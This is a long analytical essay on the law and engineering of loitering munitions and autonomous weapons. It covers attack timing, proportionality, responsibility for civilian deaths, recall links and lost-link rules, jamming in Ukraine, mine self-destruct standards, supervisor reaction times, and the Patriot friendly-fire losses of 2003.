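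The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a specific object as a separate attack, but says they all begin at activation, because people must make the legal assessment and no person takes part in the decision to strike after that point. On this view, the duty to cancel an attack lasts the full six hours. The United States has said that "mere activation" of a weapon might not be an attack at all. If the attack began only when the weapon selected a radar, there would be no attack to cancel until the last few seconds. The United States did not draw this conclusion, and a commander would still have to take constant care to spare civilians throughout the operation.

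The number of attacks matters for proportionality. Suppose an officer activates a drone with three missiles to search for three air-defence radars over six hours. Two of the radars stand on bare hills. The third is on a truck, and the officer estimates a 5% chance that its crew will park beside a clinic, where a strike would kill eight civilians.

If the whole activation is one attack, the officer might average the harm and weigh an expected 0.4 deaths (0.05 × 8) against three radars. Many commanders would accept that. If each strike is an attack, the officer also has to consider the strike beside the clinic by itself, with eight deaths for one radar. That strike may well be excessive, and if it is, the officer must find a way to rule it out. The American paper is closer to the averaging method, because it has commanders compare the risk to civilians "from the activation of the weapon" with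 the expected advantage.

Several states, including Britain, say that the advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for strikes with a common purpose and gives the example of loitering weapons sent against radars as part of an assault on an air-defence system. If aircraft can get through only once all three radars are gone, destroying the third is worth more than it would be alone. But the ICRC still assesses proportionality strike by strike. The advantage of the wider operation can count towards the strike beside the clinic, but the two harmless strikes on the hills do not offset its eight deaths. The ICRC also insists that the whole must be a finite event with defined limits, so an officer could not count the advantage of destroying every radar that the air force hopes to hit that month.

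The ICRC's method protects civilians better, because averaging can give little weight to a very bad outcome if its probability is low. Taken literally, though, the requirement that "any and all possible strikes" comply would rule out almost every weapon, since any shell might hit someone whose presence was unexpected. The requirement therefore has to be limited by the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", to which the ICRC attaches no probability.

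### A radar moves beside a clinic

Now suppose the unlikely event happens. The officer activates the drone at 06:00. At 08:00 the crew of the third radar parks beside the clinic, and at 09:00 a report of the move reaches headquarters. The radar starts transmitting at 10:00, and the drone attacks it, killing eight people in the clinic.

The drone has struck the kind of object it was meant to strike. A military radar beside a clinic is still a military objective, so the principle of distinction allows an attack on the radar itself. But the expected civilian harm has changed. The enemy may also have broken the law, since Additional Protocol I forbids using medical units to shield military objectives. Under the same treaty, however, one side's violation does not release the other from its duties to civilians.

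The legality of the launch depends partly on the precautions available to the officer at 06:00. Crews move truck-mounted radars to avoid attack, so the officer could foresee that the radar would move, though not exactly where. The clinic's location was fixed, so the officer could have entered its coordinates and set the drone to reject any radar within, say, 500 metres. The enemy could then have protected a radar by parking it near the clinic, but the restriction would have prevented the strike without requiring a link to the drone. This precaution works only if the drone can locate the source of the signal accurately and the clinic is on the map, so it would not protect a field hospital that doctors set up at 07:00.

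By 09:00 the command knows that a strike on the third radar would probably be excessive. Its legal duties then depend on what it can do.

| What the command has at 09:00 | Narrow reading of the duty to cancel | ICRC's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A working link | Must recall the drone or block the strike | The same |
| A link that the enemy is jamming | Must try, but does not break the duty if it fails | The same, but the user should have allowed for jamming before launch |
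| No link, though a drone with one could have done the job | No breach at 09:00; the choice of drone may have been one at 06:00 | The choice of drone may have been a breach |
| No link and no suitable drone with one | No breach | The drone needed a self-destruction or self-neutralisation device, and every foreseeable strike had to be lawful |

The last row shows a weakness in the ICRC's exception. A device that destroys the drone at noon, when the search is due to end, cannot prevent a strike at 10:00. It protects people from a weapon that stays active after its mission, which is not the danger that Article 57(2)(b) addresses. If the timer had ended the search after three hours, the drone would have stopped at 09:00 and the clinic would have been safe.

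A link is not enough either, because the report has to reach somebody who can act on it. The United States notes that a command divides these duties among its members. The analyst who reads the report may have no authority to recall a drone, and the officer who does may be asleep. On Britain's reading, the analyst has not broken the duty to cancel the attack, although the command may have failed to take a feasible precaution by not giving the analyst a way to reach the officer.

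The duty to cancel an attack arises only when a problem becomes apparent, so it does not arise if no report arrives. A force could exploit this by choosing not to look. The ICRC's response is that attackers must keep gathering information during the attack, as far as feasible. If nobody can contact a drone after launch, information gathered then cannot be used to stop it, so its user has more reason to check just before launch.

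### Who is responsible for harm that was unlikely

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that nobody may be responsible for the deaths an autonomous weapon causes. *Killer Robots* (2007) considers weapons that learn from experience and choose targets in ways their makers and users cannot fully predict. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could err, and they do not control what it learns later. The commander's orders influence what the weapon does but do not determine it. Punishing the machine would be meaningless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that fighting a war justly requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

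People usually argue that a commander who activates a weapon accepts the risk that it will go wrong, as with long-range artillery. Sparrow thought this argument fails at some point, because the more independently a weapon acts, the less fair it is to blame the commander for what it does.

The clinic case belongs with artillery in that distinction. The drone followed a fixed target profile, and the command was surprised by where the enemy chose to park. The officer put the chance of this at 5% and launched anyway, so the officer can answer for the risk. Sparrow's argument would be stronger if the drone had learned during the mission to mistake a clinic's equipment for a radar. The officer might have known that such software sometimes fails, but that general knowledge would be a poor basis for blaming the officer for that particular mistake.

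An officer who accepts a risk is not necessarily guilty of a crime if people die. If the risk was reasonable and the officer took every feasible precaution, the deaths may involve no legal wrong. If the officer left out an easy precaution, such as the circle around the clinic, the state may have broken IHL and may owe compensation. Criminal guilt requires more than a missed precaution. Under Additional Protocol I, launching an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach only if the person acts wilfully and knows that the attack "will cause" excessive harm. A prosecutor could hardly prove that the officer knew an event with a 5% chance would happen.

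Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, observes that when the scene changes between an ordinary weapon's launch and impact, people have traditionally regarded the result as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired did their best with what they knew. This reasoning is persuasive for a shell in flight but less so for a six-hour search, because somebody chose that duration and every extra hour raises the chance of a relevant change, as the exposure formula shows.

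An officer who launches one mission with a 5% risk of a strike beside a clinic will probably never see such a strike. A command that orders twenty such missions should expect one on average, and the chance of at least one is 64% if the missions are independent. Senior officers cannot reasonably call that bad luck. It is therefore wrong to say that only the officer who activated the weapon accepted the risk, since the people who approved the pattern of missions accepted a much larger one.

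*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes making a commander's decisions explicit through "advance control directives", modelled on the documents patients use to state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. Before the mission, the commander would work through possible events with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. Simulations would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so people could think about each decision. The commander would then sign a directive covering the weapon's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. The weapon would also keep records for later review.

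In Devitt's account, commanders are responsible only if they decide freely, have the relevant knowledge, are capable of the task and can reasonably foresee the consequences. A commander who signs after receiving only part of the facts does not meet these conditions. In the clinic case, if the directive contained the 5% estimate and a rule for radars near medical buildings, the commander who signed it would clearly have accepted the remaining risk. If the planners had known about the clinic and kept it from the commander, much of the responsibility would shift to them. If everyone had overlooked it, investigators could ask why a team whose job was to foresee such events had missed a building on the map.

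A signed directive can show who accepted a risk, but not that the risk was worth taking or that the plan will suit what happens. Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways that earlier conversations did not cover. Devitt hopes that machines will be easier, since designers can restrict what machines do and machines will not change their minds about the agreement. But a medical directive usually guides a doctor or relative at the bedside, who can see that the patient's situation differs from the one in the document. Nobody is in that position with a drone that has no link, so its directive has to cover a case like the parked radar in advance.

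## Ways to stop a weapon: recall links and automatic shut-off

A drone without a link will carry out its instructions even when they no longer fit the situation. A person can end an attack early by sending the weapon an order to stop, or a device inside the weapon can shut it off automatically. The person can act on new information, but the order has to reach the weapon. The device works without outside contact, but it responds only to conditions that its designers chose, such as an hour having passed.

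### How a stop order reaches a weapon

Bode and Watts found that manufacturers of loitering munitions typically advertise a two-way data link to a ground station and an "abort/wave-off" capability, which lets the operator stop a strike if conditions change. They caution, however, that public information reveals little about how much control operators have in practice.

If the drone in the clinic example had such a link when headquarters received the 09:00 report, an hour before the strike, somebody would first have to realise that the report concerned this drone. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that a control screen lets operators monitor a weapon and intervene when the assumptions behind the plan no longer hold. Puscas also warns that operators can trust a machine too much, and an operator who does may not look for signs of trouble.

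Next, an officer with the authority to stop the drone sends the order, and the drone's receiver has to pick it out from background noise and any jamming. The drone checks that the order is genuine. In a common method, the control station and the drone share a secret number. The station uses it to calculate a short code from the text of the order, then sends the order and the code together. The drone repeats the calculation and rejects the order if the codes differ. An enemy who does not have the secret number cannot produce a valid code, but could record a genuine order and send it again later. To prevent this, each order also carries a serial number that the drone accepts only once.

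The drone then has to carry out the order, for instance by turning away or disarming its warhead, and finally report back. If each of these six steps works 95% of the time, all six succeed only about 74% of the time.

The report back matters because an operator who hears nothing cannot tell whether the order was lost or only the reply. Suppose 80% of orders and 80% of replies get through. Out of 100 orders, 80 arrive and 64 replies come back. The operator hears nothing in the other 36 cases, but in 16 of them the drone has stopped. The operator might have a fighter shoot down a drone that is already on its way home, or might not warn the clinic because they wrongly assume the drone has stopped.

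Repeating the order helps against random interference. If each attempt has an 80% chance of getting through, at least one of three will succeed 99% of the time. Repetition helps much less against a jammer, which will probably block all three.

### The last moment to break off

An order can also arrive too late. If a weapon has to miss an object by d metres and can accelerate sideways at a metres per second squared, it needs a time t of about:

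t = √(2d/a)

The time a weapon needs to turn away from its target comes from the standard formula for distance under constant acceleration, d = ½at². For example, a small attack drone that has to miss by 50 metres and can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, needs 2.2 seconds. At 25 metres a second, it can't break off in the last 56 metres of its flight. A missile that can turn five times as hard needs only one second, but at 300 metres a second it covers 300 metres in that time. Delays in the link and the operator's reaction time make the last moment when a recall can work even earlier.

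A weapon that turns away is still armed and needs somewhere to go. An operator may be able to detonate it early instead. This needs no room to turn, but it scatters fragments over anyone below. The product report *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* describes a Ukrainian drone with this option. The operator confirms a target from up to 2 kilometres away and presses a button, and the drone flies to the target by itself, but the operator can still detonate it remotely. Software can therefore guide a weapon to its target while a person can still stop it.

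In Ukraine, the radio link often fails while the drone could still turn away. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping the MilTech War* that pilots can hand control to onboard software for the final few hundred metres, where jamming or terrain often cuts the link. At 25 metres a second, the last 300 metres take 12 seconds. The drone could still turn away for nearly ten of those seconds, but without the link nobody can order it to.

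### What a weapon does when contact fails

The lost-link rule determines what the weapon does in those seconds, or in the hours of a longer search. Its designers first have to decide how long the signal must be missing before the link counts as lost. A hill that briefly blocks the signal can end the mission if the limit is two seconds, but with a limit of ten minutes, the weapon can fly on without control for that long before the rule takes effect.

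| Lost-link rule | Cost to the user | Cost to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Loses the attack; an enemy may follow the weapon back to its crew | The armed weapon may crash on the way or on landing |
| Wait | Uses fuel and exposes the weapon to air defences; needs a second rule for when fuel runs low | No attack while it waits, but it may crash if contact never returns |
| Self-destruct | Loses the weapon as well as the attack | Fragments and debris fall wherever the weapon happens to be |
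| Continue the attack | Cannot call off an attack that has become pointless or endangers its own troops | Nobody can correct a mistake or respond when civilians arrive |

Designers can combine these rules. A drone might wait five minutes, then fly to an empty field and destroy itself there. This is safer for civilians than self-destruction on the spot, but only if the drone can still find the field. An enemy that jams the link may also jam satellite navigation.

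The risk of letting a drone continue after it loses contact depends on what it was doing at the time. If a pilot had already locked the software onto a vehicle, the drone finishes attacking the target that the pilot chose, often within seconds. If the drone was still searching, the software will choose the target itself, perhaps an hour later.

Armed forces have a strong reason to prefer this rule, because an enemy can trigger the other three with a jammer. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 60 of every 100 attack drones on their final approach. If all 60 break off, the force must launch 250 drones to complete 100 attacks. If the enemy adds jammers and cuts the link to 90 of every 100, the force needs 1,000. The extra jammers would have almost no effect on drones that continue after a lock-on.

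Civilians may be harmed when an attack continues after something has gone wrong. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, reports a warning about this from Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president. According to Beskrestnov, electronic warfare can neither shoot down nor redirect these drones. Drones that can no longer reach their targets still attack the city. This could be because of a programmed rule or because operators dive failing drones into whatever is below.

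### How jamming in Ukraine encouraged attacks without a link

In late 2024, a typical small attack drone in Ukraine still needed its pilot until impact. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer then serving with a Ukrainian drone team, found such drones "highly susceptible" to jamming and left disillusioned. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) uses Jajcay's story to show how much has changed since. Axe writes that AI guidance came into large-scale use in 2025 for short-range drones and in 2026 for fixed-wing drones, which attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

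In the most common method, a person chooses the target before the link fails. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, Reuters, November 2025) describes how the drone locks onto the image of a target in its camera and can keep flying towards it after the pilot loses contact. Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some of them in thousands of drones, and said that a human must make any decision to strike. A pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that a strike 20 kilometres away on what appeared to be a Russian tank would have been impossible without the software.

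Mex's account also suggests that the pilot's choice of target can be approximate. The software is trained to recognise cars, motorcycles and other objects. If the pilot sets a mark while still 2 or 3 kilometres from a car, Mex explained, the software adjusts to the car. This is useful when there is one car on an empty road, but when two are close together the software might settle on the wrong one, and the pilot cannot correct it once the link has failed.

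Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video, intercepted by Russian forces, from a Ukrainian drone that locks onto its target and continues after losing the signal. One recording is too little evidence to judge how often the method fails. People in the industry told Reuters that the software often still needs improvement and that its performance depends on battlefield conditions.

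Armed forces can add this ability to many kinds of drones. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes standalone modules of compact chips with software, and sometimes cameras, that fit both small attack drones and long-range ones. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, the country's long-range drones navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite pictures and switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach. The ministry's account describes how the system should work, so it is not evidence of how well the system works under fire.

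It is less clear who chooses the targets of the Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes (2026) in early September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day, and that most strikes used AI guidance and targeting. That could mean that the software follows a vehicle an operator has marked, or that it picks the vehicle itself. The figure is good evidence of scale if the source is right, but it doesn't show how many targets a person chose.

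On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarise a New York Times investigation of the attack. Ukrainian investigators believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to the station and that its software was to pick the final target there, such as a propane tank. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. It had no link through which operators could recall it.

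The investigators concluded this because the drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. The drones also carried small Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars, with stored images of the terrain and code for recognising targets. All of this evidence comes from one side in the war, although reporters saw the wreckage of two of the drones. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

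A stop link might have let an operator divert the drone before it reached the building. But the operators meant to attack a petrol station in a city, so the link would have helped only if they were willing to abandon the attack.

The evidence for an earlier case is weaker. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-powered Terminator drones made first killings without human control* reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, that ten drones in a one-time test flew to a preset area, chose their own targets and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed.

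Both sides are still testing such weapons. According to Meduza, Ukraine says that Russia has tested them in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says that Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea. Meduza adds that, until the July attack, armed forces had used machine vision at scale only after an operator had chosen the target. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, similarly treats drones and missiles that continue homing after losing their operator as already in use, but cites Ukrainian intelligence for reports of weapons that can choose what to attack.

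Jammers have become less useful to both sides as a result. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged that by mid-2026 Russian electronic warfare had failed to keep pace with Ukraine's AI-guided drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that in July Ukraine announced its first confirmed interception of the AI version of Russia's Molniya drone. Ukraine had to shoot the drone down because there was no signal to jam.

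But armed forces can also respond to jamming by protecting the link. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video without any radio signal. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Kostiuk and colleagues note that the cable makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control. Russian versions usually fly 10 to 25 kilometres, although some reports mention 65.

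A Hornet that flies 200 kilometres is far beyond the reach of such a cable. To stay in contact at that range, an operator needs a satellite or a chain of radio relays. Russia began to put Starlink satellite terminals on its drones in large numbers around January 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Jamming makes a link more expensive, most of all at long range, but some forces pay for one rather than give up control.

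### Shut-off devices and the law on mines

For more than a century, mines have raised the problem of weapons that outlast their users' control. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. The time limit also restricts the area a mine can threaten, since a mine in a two-knot current drifts two nautical miles in that hour.

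The same convention requires some weapons to become harmless after a specific event. Anchored contact mines must do so as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. A comparable device on a drone could disarm the warhead when the drone leaves its search area. The convention's mine rules are worded to cover only contact mines, so they would not apply to a sonar-triggered mine like CAPTOR.

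Amended Protocol II to the CCW, adopted in 1996, sets numerical standards for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that disables it when an essential part, such as the battery, runs down. With both features, no more than one in 1,000 activated mines may still work as a mine after 120 days. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans all anti-personnel mines for the states that have joined it.

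In a field of 1,000 mines, the standard allows up to 100 to fail to self-destruct within 30 days and one to still work after 120 days. If 100 fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable 99 of them. Those 99 still contain explosives, and a clearance team cannot safely assume that any of them is disabled. If each mine has a one-in-1,000 chance of still working after 120 days, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

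Most of the danger that the standard permits comes before the first deadline. All 1,000 mines may stay active for 30 days, for a total of 30,000 mine-days. The 100 failures could add at most 9,000 more over the next 90 days. A shorter timer can therefore reduce the danger much more than a better backup. Some American scatterable mines have a setting that makes them self-destruct after four hours, which would reduce the 30,000 mine-days to about 170.

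The standard concerns how states design mines, and the protocol sets up no inspections. Mines can fail much more often in the field than manufacturers or armed forces claim. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, examined the roughly 118,000 self-destructing mines that American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon claimed a failure rate of one in 10,000, which would have left about 12 duds. A clearance contractor reported nearly 2,000 duds in one of Kuwait's seven clearance sectors.

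That is at least 1.7% of all the mines used, or more than 100 times the claimed rate, though still well within the protocol's 10% limit. The true share could be higher, because the count covers only one sector. It could also be lower by the protocol's measure, which counts only activated mines, because some of the duds may never have armed. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern found a similar gap for the M85, a cluster bomblet with a self-destruct device. They estimated in 2007 that about 10% had failed in southern Lebanon, compared with about 1% in tests.

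A dead battery is also a less reliable safeguard in a drone than in a mine. A mine that needs electricity to explode becomes inert when its battery runs out, but a drone falls, and its warhead may explode on impact or remain live on the ground. Meduza reports that some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. A drone therefore needs a device that disarms the warhead as well as one that ends the search, and engineers have to test the two separately.

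### Whether a stop link creates more danger than it removes

The main military objection to a stop link, as with LOCAAS, is that the enemy can attack it. An enemy can jam the link, use its signals to locate the weapon or its crew, or try to send false orders. Kostiuk and colleagues list all of these as ordinary forms of electronic warfare. An enemy can also intercept what a link transmits, as when the intercepted Ukrainian video showed Russian forces what the drone's camera saw.

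These dangers depend heavily on what the link carries. A pilot who steers a drone needs to receive live video and send commands constantly. A stop order is one short message. The weapon needs only a receiver to get it, so it can stay silent and the enemy cannot locate it by its transmissions. The crew transmits only to stop an attack, so on most missions the enemy cannot locate the crew that way either. But a silent weapon cannot send video or confirm that it has stopped, so someone has to learn in another way that the attack should be stopped. In the clinic example, a report to headquarters would be enough.

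A short message is also harder to jam. Suppose steering a drone takes 10,000 bits a second, and a stop order with its authentication code takes 100 bits in total. If the transmitter spreads the order over a full second at the same power, each bit gets 100 times as much energy. In open air, a jammer's signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the order could get through about ten times closer to the jammer. If jamming blocks steering commands within 2 kilometres of the jammer, the stop order might still reach a drone 200 metres away, which is eight seconds' flight at 25 metres a second. Hills, antennas and stronger jammers would change these figures, but sending less data would still help.

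If the enemy blocks the stop order, a weapon programmed to continue behaves as if it had no link, and the user loses only the chance to stop the attack. Jamming is therefore a strong objection to a weapon that needs a pilot until impact, but a weak one to a receiver that accepts only a stop order.

Takeover is a more serious danger, and authentication reduces it only while the secret numbers stay secret. The Zaporizhzhia investigators could examine the captured drone's computer because its data was not encrypted. If a force stored the same secret in every weapon and protected it as poorly, an enemy who recovered one dud could stop all of them. Giving each weapon a different secret would limit the loss to the captured weapon. Designers can also make the receiver accept only an order to stop, so that even an enemy with the secret could not redirect the weapon at its owner's troops.

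A weapon with a timed design can stop without receiving an order. The drone in the clinic example could need a fresh permission every half hour to continue its search. Once the report arrived at 09:00, the officer would stop sending permissions, and the drone would shut down by 09:30 even if the enemy was jamming the link. But the enemy could also end any search by jamming the link for half an hour. Where checkpoints are feasible and valuable, CNAS accepts them as a way for a controller to stop, continue or change an attack, but it does not accept them as a general requirement.

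A satellite link makes a weapon depend on the company that runs the link. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that Ukraine relies on a single provider and that "geofencing", which switches the service off in chosen areas, is a risk. A weapon that needs repeated permission to keep operating might therefore shut down because of a commercial decision, while one that stops only when it receives an order would continue.

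Even an unreliable stop link can be worth having. In the earlier example, a command that ordered twenty missions with a 5% risk each could expect one strike beside a clinic. If, in half of such cases, the warning arrived in time and the stop order got through, the command could expect one such strike in forty missions. It must weigh this benefit against the price of the receivers and the attacks it might lose to false stop orders. For a weapon that searches for hours near civilians, the benefit of a one-way receiver will usually outweigh these drawbacks.

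## Whether a human supervisor can intervene in time

A receiver for stop orders is useful only if somebody sends the order early enough. The supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it, decide to stop the attack and give the order. A veto can prevent harm only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < T

where T is the time from the first sign of the problem to the last moment when an order still works. It is a little shorter than the time to impact, because a weapon needs room to turn away, and a failed radio link ends it early. The legal duty to suspend an attack arises only when the problem becomes apparent, so a supervisor who is slow to understand may never reach it.

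### Seconds for a missile battery, minutes for a drone

Suppose an air-defence battery will fire automatically 12 seconds after its software labels an object a missile, unless the operator stops it. The operator takes 2 seconds to notice the label, 6 to compare the object's height, speed and course with those of a real missile, 2 to decide and 1 to press the stop button. These steps take 11 seconds, leaving one to spare. If the operator was looking at another screen for three seconds, or wants to ask headquarters, the battery fires before the operator can stop it.

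The crew can't simply take longer to decide. If the object is a missile, each second of delay brings it closer to the people the battery protects, who may include the crew.

If the operator of a Patriot air-defence battery is too slow, the outcome depends on the battery's mode. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort the missile in flight, which adds some seconds to T.

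A slow loitering munition gives its supervisor much more time. If a drone flying at 25 metres a second selects a truck 3 kilometres away, it arrives in 120 seconds, and an order to abort works for about the first 118. A supervisor who watches only this drone might need 50 seconds to see that the truck is civilian and call off the attack. Waiting usually risks nothing worse than losing the target.

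### One supervisor and many weapons

If the same supervisor has twelve drones and looks at each one's picture for ten seconds in turn, a drone that selects a truck just after the supervisor looks away will wait 110 seconds for the next look. The average wait is about 50 seconds. The supervisor also takes longer to understand each picture, because they have to recall where that drone is and what it was sent to attack.

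| Illustrative times in seconds | Missile battery | One drone | One of twelve drones, average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 | 5 | 55 |
| Understand | 6 | 30 | 45 |
| Decide | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Act | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 50 | 115 |
| Time available | 12 | 118 | 118 |

The average wait is just short enough, but the supervisor would be too late in nearly half of all cases. With six drones, the longest wait is 50 seconds, so the supervisor would always be in time.

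An alarm that identified the drone about to attack would let the supervisor look at it immediately. It would not help much if several drones found targets together, as they might over a convoy. The supervisor needs a minute to understand each case, decide and act, and so would finish the first after 65 seconds and the second after 125, which is too late to intervene. The other ten drones would attack before the supervisor had checked them.

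In an experiment published in 2007, Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel monitor and redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, participants performed significantly worse and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to suffer when an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time. For example, if each missile needed one minute of attention in every twenty, an operator would be busy 60% of the time with 12 missiles and 80% with 16.

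These missiles needed new instructions only occasionally, so the result does not show that one person can check the targets of 12 weapons. Checking targets takes more attention, and all 12 may need it at once.

Having too little to do is also a problem. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode, 2025) describes air-defence operators who have nothing useful to do until they suddenly have to act, often within a couple of seconds. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the Patriot crews, described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

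### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that nine of these stopped ballistic missiles and two destroyed allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. The Army at first told crews not to use the mode, but ballistic missiles left too little time for manual control, and crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent, and he warned of the danger in a 1992 paper.

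On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile because its flight path fitted the target profile. The crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radar missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a coded query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and they fired when no answer came.

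Several safeguards had failed together. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power loss that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for another query that all coalition aircraft could answer. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The target profile also covered anti-radar missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have.

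The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hawley puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The inquiry's figure seems more reliable because the inquiry had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder, though Hawley may be counting only the last part of the process.

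If the crew did have a minute, they had time to think about the object they had noticed, but the symbol and the missing reply both indicated an enemy missile. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators found no negligence and nobody faced discipline.

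After this loss, commanders told units to keep their launchers on standby. The software stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready", which was supposed to give people a chance to check the target again.

On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, in an F/A-18 near Karbala. According to US Central Command's findings, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake, as did a second battery seconds later. Each report made the other units more confident, and the centre ordered two missiles launched.

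Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference had produced a false missile track and the officer at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the missile it fired then searched for its target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

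If Hawley is right, the second look helped cause the accident, because the officer thought one more human decision was still to come when it had already been made. The Army's board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, which Hawley considers hindsight. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

On either account, involving more people gave little protection. If three operators each misjudge one object in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will misjudge the same object one time in a thousand. But if they all rely on the same false track, all three may be wrong nearly one time in ten.

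The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, linked both losses to the amount of friendly air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Some 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could lead to a death. At such a rate, a crew could watch the screen for weeks without seeing the software make a serious mistake, and learn to trust it.

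### What changed afterwards

After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again in that campaign, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. British commanders wanted every aircraft to test its transponder with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

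The Army later replaced the standby practice with a feature called Weapon Safe. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that operators must explicitly consent to each engagement while the feature is on. It does not speed up the operator's decision, but the battery does not fire if the operator runs out of time.

The Army also added oversight to the chain of command and taught crews to question the software's classifications, with mixed results. In a 2006 test of new software, Hawley's team found that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were "all-too-frequent" in simulated engagements. By 2017, training was still not much longer, and the Army was still moving soldiers to other jobs before they became experts.

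### Friendly fire since 2024

The closest recent parallel is from December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. It shot down one and narrowly missed another. Navy investigators called the incident entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication, rushed training and failed equipment (Seck, 2025, *Five minutes of chaos*).

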